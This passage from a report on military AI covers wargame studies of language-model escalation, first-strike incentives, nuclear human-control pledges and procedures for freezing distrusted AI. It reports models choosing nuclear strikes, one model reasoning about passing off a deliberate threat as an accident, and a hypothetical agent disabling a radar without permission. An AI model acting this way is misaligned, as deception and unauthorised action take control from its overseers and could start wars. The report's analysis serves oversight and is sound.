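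All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the neutral scenario, which began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and the model used nuclear weapons about once per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them in any scenario. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without later safety training. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and its stated justification for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No company sells that version as a finished product, and the researchers call their study a proof of concept.

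Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to play a game about a crisis near Taiwan. The teams advised the American president and could choose from 21 actions over two moves. Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each simulating a team's discussion.

GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions. For the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o, this was true of only ten and nine actions, respectively. These counts can mislead, because a difference over whether to open fire matters more than one over domestic defence production. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. It did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation but ranked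 protecting American lives above it.

The models were also poor substitutes for a team because they played much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Their simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", so a commander who wants to hear arguments against a plan would not get them this way.

The most alarming results are from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a ladder of 30 options. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

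At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the four games without a deadline and lost them all. In the eight games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six.

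All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it. In his main text, Payne attributes the other two cases to a random accident in the game that escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out war, though some of his footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose it.

No independent repetition of Payne's game appears to be public, but a larger test in August 2026 found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. They put each question to eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of every model's answers, but nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent.

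The two studies conflict less than it seems, because Payne counted games and Jensen's team counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both players. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 percent of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in 31 independent decisions would be

1 − 0.981³¹ ≈ 0.45.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Payne's models could win or lose against an opponent that was also escalating, and they sometimes faced a deadline.

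Jensen's team also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models one decision in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

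This sensitivity also means that users can restrain a model. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's game with one small model. When they instructed it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and its nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten runs of each version. A staff officer who wants bold options could also just as easily write an instruction that makes the model more likely to escalate.

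A game can show that a model is capable of something, such as abandoning its restraint when a deadline approaches, but not how often a fielded system would do so. The fielded system would have different instructions, secret documents and people who make the decision. The models in these studies are also older than GPT-6 Astra. A trial of real crisis staffs, with and without the model they use, would be better evidence.

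### When striking first seems to pay

A government could start a war without any bad advice if it feared losing its command system in a surprise attack. Suppose it values peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck first at −100. If it waits and the chance of being struck is *p*, its expected result is −100*p*. Striking first is better only if *p* exceeds 50 percent. In general, the threshold is

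cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first.

Now suppose the government depends on command software that a surprise attack would disable. Being struck first is then worth −200, so the threshold falls to 25 percent. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of attack would have waited before, but with this software it strikes, even though its enemy has done nothing new.

A reliable fallback raises the threshold again. If it works 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from being struck is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, and the threshold is 42 percent.

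| Situation | Striking first | Being struck first | Striking pays if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | −50 | −100 | 50% |
| Dependence on fragile software | −50 | −200 | 25% |
| The same, with a fallback that works 80% of the time | −50 | −120 | 42% |
| Both sides depend on fragile software | −30 | −200 | 15% |
| Both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons whoever strikes first | −95 | −100 | 95% |

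If the enemy also depends on fragile software, a first strike would weaken its retaliation, so the side that strikes first might lose only 30. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this spiral of fear in 1960.

An ordinary outage could start the spiral. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance of attack in the next hour when its command software suddenly stops. An attacker would disable the software first 80 percent of the time, and the software fails by itself in 2 percent of hours. The chance of an attack is now

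0.01 × 0.8 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 29 percent.

That is above the 25 percent threshold for a dependent government but below the 42 percent threshold for a government with a fallback. Dependence therefore makes an outage more dangerous even if nobody caused it.

Better information can calm a crisis, but it can also prompt an attack. Suppose a government puts the chance of an enemy attack at 40 percent and uses AI to monitor the enemy's launch sites. The AI detects preparations 90 percent of the time when an attack is coming and wrongly reports them 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If the AI reports no preparations, the chance of attack falls to 7 percent, and even a government willing to strike first at 25 percent should wait. If it does report preparations, the chance rises to 86 percent, so about one such report in seven is false. A government willing to strike first at 50 percent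 would have waited without the AI, but might attack after such a report.

The model fits conventional war better than nuclear war. A nuclear power with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate after almost any attack, so striking it first would be nearly as disastrous as being struck. The threshold for striking first is therefore close to 100 percent (last row of the table). The danger is greater if a conventional attack also threatens nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. This could happen by mistake if a target list labelled a nuclear command bunker as an ordinary headquarters.

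### Whether a failure could lose a war

The value of −200 assumes that losing the command software would double the damage of a surprise attack, which nobody has measured. If CSIS is right that Maven multiplied the first day's strikes on Iran by ten, losing it that morning might have cut them from 1,000 to about 100. The United States could probably have recovered, because Iran could not invade it. A small country that lost its software when it had to stop an invasion in the first days might be defeated before it could recover.

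A compromised system is much more likely to cause a defeat than an accidental error or a chance outage, because an enemy who had already compromised it could choose when it failed and have troops ready to advance. A random failure is unlikely to come at a decisive moment. If a system has one serious outage a year, the chance that it falls on the first day of a war is about 0.3 percent. Ukraine's front did not collapse during Starlink's outage of July 2025.

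### An attack that nobody ordered

Suppose an American AI agent, sent to spy on a Chinese military network during a crisis, shuts down an air defence radar without permission. To China, this would look like preparation for an air raid. Washington could say that nobody ordered the shutdown, but China might not believe it, since Washington would probably say the same if somebody had.

If China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the act was deliberate, a denial barely changes this. Suppose an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 percent of the time. After the denial, the chance that the act was deliberate is still

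0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49 percent.

Evidence is more persuasive if a guilty government would struggle to produce it. If an innocent government could supply convincing logs 60 percent of the time and a guilty one only 10 percent, such logs would reduce the chance of guilt to about 14 percent. But the logs might reveal how the agent got in and what else it had found, so an innocent government might refuse to share them. Self-deleting agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE might leave few logs to share.

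A government may not know at first whether an agent from its own country carried out an attack. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. If a minister denies responsibility on the first day and has to admit on the ninth that the agent was American, other governments may not believe the next denial. A third party could also have steered the agent to provoke a war between the two countries.

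Payne's game included a form of this problem by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive action. This happened at least once in 86 percent of matches. The player whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident, but the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate move. In one match, Claude reasoned that it might be able to use its own accident to disguise a deliberate nuclear threat. A real government could likewise order an attack and blame the software.

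In the second move of a game run by Lamparth's team, an American AI weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the players had to plan a response to China. The human teams' choices depended on whether China seemed to want escalation. But the players knew that the weapon had malfunctioned, so the game didn't test whether China would believe it was a malfunction.

An AI system could also create false evidence of an order. The Irregular Warfare Center describes AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread after India struck Pakistan on 10 May 2025. If that account is right, leaders in a future crisis may need to check whether a rival's apparent orders are real as carefully as they check their own warnings.

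### Promises about nuclear weapons

Most nuclear powers say that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists commitments from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France and similar statements from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. In June 2025, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted only "just over half" of the nine nuclear powers (SIPRI, 2025), probably because it required a more explicit statement.

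These promises differ in scope. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to another paper from SIPRI (2025). In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders affirmed human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had falsely reported an attack would satisfy the 2024 wording. The 2022 wording would also cover the warning system, although having an officer forward its report unchecked might count as human involvement.

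SIPRI noted in October 2025 that states had yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. The European Leadership Network proposes a minimum standard, under which decision-makers must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The officers who handled the 1979 false alarm met much of that standard, since they could check the sensors and had a few minutes to do so.

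On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It calls on states to publish policies that keep such systems under human control and unable to start a nuclear attack by themselves, according to the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

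The Observer Research Foundation thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might limit their strategy later. They may also see value in ambiguity. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, because it leaves people less able to back down. A state that wanted this advantage would have a reason to make only vague promises, even though this would increase the risk of accidents.

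### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House said the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed to a separate "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November. President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

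The announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents gave no start date and did not specify what would count as an incident or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different examples of what might count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

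A channel could make a denial more believable if one side used it to warn the other before the other discovered the attack. Suppose an innocent government would send such a warning half the time, and a guilty one only 5 percent of the time, because a warning would spoil the surprise. If the chance that the act was deliberate was 50 percent without the warning, it falls to about 9 percent with it. This works only if the government detects its agent's mistake quickly. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. Military agents are a harder case, because a warning would reveal a secret operation, and a government might prefer to hope that the other side never noticed.

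Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, or that the exchange due by November took place.

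## How can a force keep working when its AI is lost or distrusted?

A government has less reason to strike first in a crisis if its forces can keep fighting without their command software. Armies already plan for the loss of a radio, and they can plan for the loss of AI in the same way.

### Four ways to send a message

Under a method called PACE (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency), staff choose four means of communication for each pair of units that must talk, and the order in which to try them. A typical plan in Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026) starts with secure FM radio, then satellite calls, then high-frequency (HF) radio, and finally an infrared strobe light or a runner.

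The lower layers usually carry much less. Modern War Institute's *PACE Communications Card* (2025) gives a sample plan for a division and its brigades. Its primary layer is a set of shared digital rooms for maps, orders and small files. The alternate is a satellite link that opens for 30 to 60 seconds at a time and carries no free text. The third layer is Link-16, a military data link, for tracks and mission data only, and the last is HF radio, couriers and paper orders. A language model that summarises patrol reports would receive no reports over the second or third layer, so it would be useless there even if it worked perfectly.

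Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, said in August 2026 that traditional PACE plans "are dead". An enemy can jam several frequency bands at once while soldiers waste time trying one radio after another, and each transmission may reveal where they are. McFarlane wants software to split and encrypt each message and send the pieces over several routes at the same time. That should help against jamming, but a fault in the software could then disable every route.

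He objects mainly to trying the layers in sequence, which one regiment avoids without new software. The 11th Armored Cavalry plays the enemy at the National Training Center in California. Its commander says in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’’* (2026) that the regiment sends information over all four layers all the time, so losing one doesn't slow it down. But more transmissions give a real enemy more to detect.

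### One brigade, four layers

Suppose a brigade headquarters has to turn a report of a launcher into an order to fire. Its plan for losing AI might look like this.

| Layer | What still works | Time per target | What triggers the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AI support | Searching, combining sources, ranking, drafting | 3 minutes (an officer's claim) | No answer for five minutes, or two known positions wrong |
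| A second supplier's model, on the brigade's own computers | Summaries and drafts from local data | 6 minutes (assumed) | The computers fail, or patrols contradict the model twice |
| Simple software without AI | Digital map, text messages, range calculations | 2–3 hours (the same officer's estimate) | Power or network fails, or staff distrust the map |
| Paper maps and voice radio | Reported positions, short orders, fire on a few targets | 5 hours (assumed) | None; staff move back up when a higher layer passes its checks |

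The triggers are also assumed. The two figures that are not assumed come from Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero, who described a drill in Morocco to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). He said a decision took three minutes with Maven that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. He estimated the older time rather than comparing two timed trials.

In 12 hours at these speeds, a team that handles one target at a time would get through 240 with full AI, 120 with the second model, about five with simple software and two on paper. The commander therefore needs to decide beforehand which targets to give up.

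The slowdown depends heavily on the task. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH-2, human staff produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, about 400 times as fast per plan. But not all of the AI's plans would have worked, a general told Breaking Defense (2025). In a later experiment, DASH-3, people took around 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's options were viable. If those figures hold in war, a force that lost its AI would plan more slowly and produce worse plans. But the comparison overstates the software's advantage because it sets the best machine against typical people.

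The second model needs its own computers so that a single fault doesn't disable both models. If staff suspect the data that both models use, they should skip the second layer and go straight to the third.

A unit can have a backup and still fight poorly with it. Brigades that visit the National Training Center can usually find a radio that works, but they lose the digital map and have to rely on crackling voice calls or text messages. Officers of the opposing regiment told Breaking Defense that the visitors' decisions then slow down and their units attack separately, so the regiment can defeat them one at a time. In the regiment, the combat officer at the front, rather than the technicians, decides when to switch to another means of communication.

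Units also need to know what to do when no orders arrive. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends relying on commander's intent, a statement of what an operation should achieve, so that separated units can coordinate through a shared understanding of the mission. This works on every layer because units receive the statement before the fighting starts.

### When the system runs but nobody trusts it

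Staff know to use the fallback when a screen goes blank, but not when it still works and may be wrong. In Ivy Mass, the May 2026 exercise that tested NGC2 under attack, the opposing force had a dozen high-powered jammers but found that weakening communications could be more effective than blocking them. Soldiers who knew an enemy was jamming them used their sensing equipment, while those who suspected a fault wasted time on repairs, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* (2026). An enemy might gain in the same way by slightly biasing a target list.

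The Department of Defense's weapons directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. It also restates the department's principle that people must be able to deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour. It doesn't specify who should do what when a headquarters distrusts its command software, and no armed force appears to have published such a procedure. A brigade could use a six-step procedure.

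| Step | Who must be able to order it | Time (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault through an independent channel | Anyone, including a patrol or an allied battery | Minutes |
| Freeze the system's authority to act | The duty officer, without asking | Under a minute |
| Preserve the records | The duty officer; outside specialists make the copies | An hour |
| Compare past outputs with raw data | The intelligence chief | Half a day |
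| Restore a known version | The brigade commander; two administrators carry it out | Half a day |
| Return authority by stages | The brigade commander, and the division for the last stage | Days |

A warning about suspect software should come through a channel that the software doesn't control. Developers are working on algorithms for NGC2 that would show users whether they face jamming or a fault. These should help, but an intruder in NGC2 might block their alerts. A patrol reporting by voice radio is more independent, but voices can be faked. The regiment at the National Training Center has used AI to imitate visiting commanders giving orders. Callers therefore have to prove who they are, for instance with the two-word challenge and response in the Modern War Institute's sample plan. Otherwise an enemy who couldn't break into the system could still get it frozen by sending a fake warning.

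To freeze the system, staff withdraw its permission to send orders, move drones or change records, and cut its outside connections. They don't need proof. If *C* is the cost of freezing a sound system and *L* the cost of leaving a bad one running, freezing is worthwhile when the chance that the system is bad exceeds

*C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If leaving a bad system running would do ten times as much harm as freezing a good one, freezing is justified once the chance that the system is bad exceeds 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent. A duty officer who had to wake the commander first would probably wait for stronger evidence. Freezing doesn't cancel orders the system has already sent, so staff must also radio the units that received them.

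Staff should copy the records before anyone restarts the system, because restarting can erase its working memory. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes a continuous archive of outputs, decisions and operators' inputs. If the brigade kept this archive on a separate computer, most of the copying would already be done.

Analysts then compare old outputs with the original video and radio reports, which they need to get from the sensors' own storage. They can find out when the trouble began by checking the middle of the suspect period, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Ten rounds narrow 30 days to less than an hour (720 hours ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.7 hours). This assumes that the fault shows in every relevant output once it begins. If it appears only occasionally, analysts would need to check many cases in each round.

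The date the fault began indicates which version to restore. A copy from after that date may contain the same fault, while an older one lacks recent security patches and should stay off the network until administrators add them. If the fault came from poisoned training data, every version of that model may have it, and the brigade would have to use the second supplier's model. The brigade must also correct the records that the faulty version changed, or the restored software will repeat the errors.

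The restored system can first run without anyone using its output, then make recommendations, then send orders that a person has approved, and finally take minor actions on its own. Checking 300 outputs at each stage would take five people about ten hours, and would show an error rate below 1 percent if all were correct. A commander under attack will be tempted to skip these checks, so the division should approve the move to the last stage. If the brigade can't reach the division, a person should keep approving every order.

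Staff also need to practise these steps. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) recommends trials with deliberate faults. A brigade could plant a false launcher in its training data feed once a month and time how long staff take to freeze the system.

### Systems that headquarters cannot recall

A duty officer can freeze a nearby server, but not a drone whose radio link an enemy is jamming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this link, or "tether", as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Armed forces therefore want drones that can continue alone when the link is jammed, but the same jamming prevents headquarters from recalling them.

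In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or nonexistent. He expects AI to help, for example by tracking targets after a system loses contact with its operator. But he warns that the rules on authority, the tests and the training have not kept up, and that adversaries will exploit the gap. Among other steps, he recommends clarifying who holds authority over an AI system throughout its life and testing AI in battlefield conditions absent from its training. Companies that work on defence and AI, including Leidos and Primer AI, supported the report, although the council says it controls the content.

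*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also warns that machine-learning systems are unpredictable in unfamiliar conditions. An enemy who jams a drone's control link will probably also use decoys and smoke, so the drone may lose its operator just when it meets conditions it wasn't trained for.

One answer is to set the machine's limits before it leaves. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that designers should build the commander's intent into the software, because stopping to ask a person slows the system and offers that person few options. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute imagines a scout drone cut off by jamming. It visits a list of areas in order and looks for listed types of equipment. If it finds one, it flies back towards its operator until the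 link returns, then reports the position. The drone never needs to fire, so a person can still reject its report. But a launcher may have moved by the time the report arrives, so some commanders will want the drone to attack at once.

The Pentagon's directive permits some attacks without a link to an operator. A weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. If it can't stay within those limits and has no link, it must stop. The directive exempts cyber capabilities, so these limits don't apply to agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, which would be among the hardest systems to recall.

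A force could also make authority expire. Eurasia Review recommends credentials that expire for AI tools in exercises, and an attack drone could similarly lose its permission to fire after a set time without contact. Suppose jamming interrupts the link for 20 minutes on average, and an interruption is equally likely to end in any minute, however long it has lasted. The share of interruptions that outlast a limit of *T* minutes is

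e^(−*T*/20).

| Permission expires after | Interruptions that end the drone's permission | Longest time it could attack after losing contact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 61% | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 37% | 20 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 5% | 60 minutes |

A short limit wastes many missions, while a long one gives a faulty drone up to an hour to attack the wrong people. An enemy who learns the limit can also jam for slightly longer than that. The right limit depends on how much harm the drone could do. A scout drone could reasonably search for hours, and a drone attacking ships far from civilian traffic could have a longer limit than one over a town.

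### Keeping skills that machines replaced

The US Navy dropped a manual skill, navigation by the stars, and later brought it back. Its university officer-training program stopped teaching it in 2000, and the Naval Academy followed in 2006. The admiral in charge of training explained in LAist's *U.S. Navy brings back navigation by the stars for officers* that young officers had to learn a complex electronic system and "we don't have infinite training time available". The academy resumed the lessons in 2015. Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats* calls the return overdue, since a 1997 exercise had already documented serious weaknesses in the Pentagon's networks.

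The academy's revival of celestial navigation was modest. Its course spent three hours on the subject, according to Arneson (2015) in *Charting a New Course*, though nearly 600 midshipmen also encountered it on summer cruises. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that the class taught theory well but wouldn't soon have students plotting courses, and that even a skilled navigator may be several miles off. That is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but not for entering a harbour. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute adds that star sightings can verify GPS, so the skill can help crews detect a false position as well as find their own when GPS is lost.

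People lose such skills when they don't use them. In May 2025 a Missouri Air National Guard group flew transport aircraft for four days under a simulated cyber-attack. Airmen ran half a mile carrying sticky notes, and planners drew missions on whiteboards. Pilots navigated by clock, paper chart and landmarks, which all of them had learned to do but few had done recently. The officer who planned the exercise called this "kind of a shocking revelation" in Task & Purpose's *This National Guard unit went completely analog to simulate a cyber attack*. The group still flew its missions, but the rest of the base carried on as normal, so the exercise was easier than a real attack would be.

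Well-practised troops can do much better. In a NATO exercise in Germany, Polish special forces set aside much of their technology and crossed nearly 100 kilometres while thousands of American soldiers searched for them, according to TechRadar's *Polish Elite troops went 'low-tech' to evade drones*. They relied on map reading, then launched a drone with a dummy explosive at their target. An ordinary brigade staff probably couldn't match these extensively trained elite troops, but it could start with something like the whiteboard maps that soldiers kept at Fort Irwin.

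Frequent practice under interference also helps people recognise it. Feeney (2026), in *Emulating the invisible threat*, describes a device that the Army wired into vehicles at the Ivy Mass exercise to imitate jamming without transmitting. Soldiers had to work out whether they faced a broken cable, failed hardware or an attack. Reports of overcoming interference rose from the usual two or three per exercise to hundreds. The increase mostly reflects how much interference the organisers created, but it also means soldiers had hundreds of chances to practise.

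### The price of caution

Working without AI one day a month would take up about 5 percent of a staff's 240 working days a year. Keeping extra people would be a far larger burden. In the brigade example, matching even half of the full AI's output with simple software would take about 25 teams instead of one. No brigade could keep that many teams in reserve, so its fallback plan has to cover fewer tasks.

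An enemy who accepts more risk avoids some of these drawbacks. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College's press, warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems and countermeasures faster, American superiority will come in "shrinking windows". Such an enemy's drones would keep attacking after losing their link, while American drones would turn back once their permissions expired. Some of the enemy's drones would hit the wrong targets, including his own troops, but a government losing a war may accept that.

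Too much distrust is also harmful, because a staff that suspends its software after every odd result would lose much of the speed the software provides. Daniels wants training to give troops "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt".

Suppose a brigade that trains only with AI can handle 100 targets a day with it and 20 without it. One that also practises without AI handles 95 and 50. If AI is unavailable on a share *d* of days, the second brigade does better on average only when

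95(1 − *d*) + 50*d* > 100(1 − *d*) + 20*d*,

which means when *d* is above one-seventh, or 14 percent. If AI fails less often than that, the critics of caution are right about the average. But an enemy who can disable the software will do so on the day he attacks, when the brigade that practised can handle 50 targets and the other only 20. The practice is therefore worth most to a force that expects to defend against a capable enemy, and least to one that can choose when to attack an enemy with few jammers or hackers.
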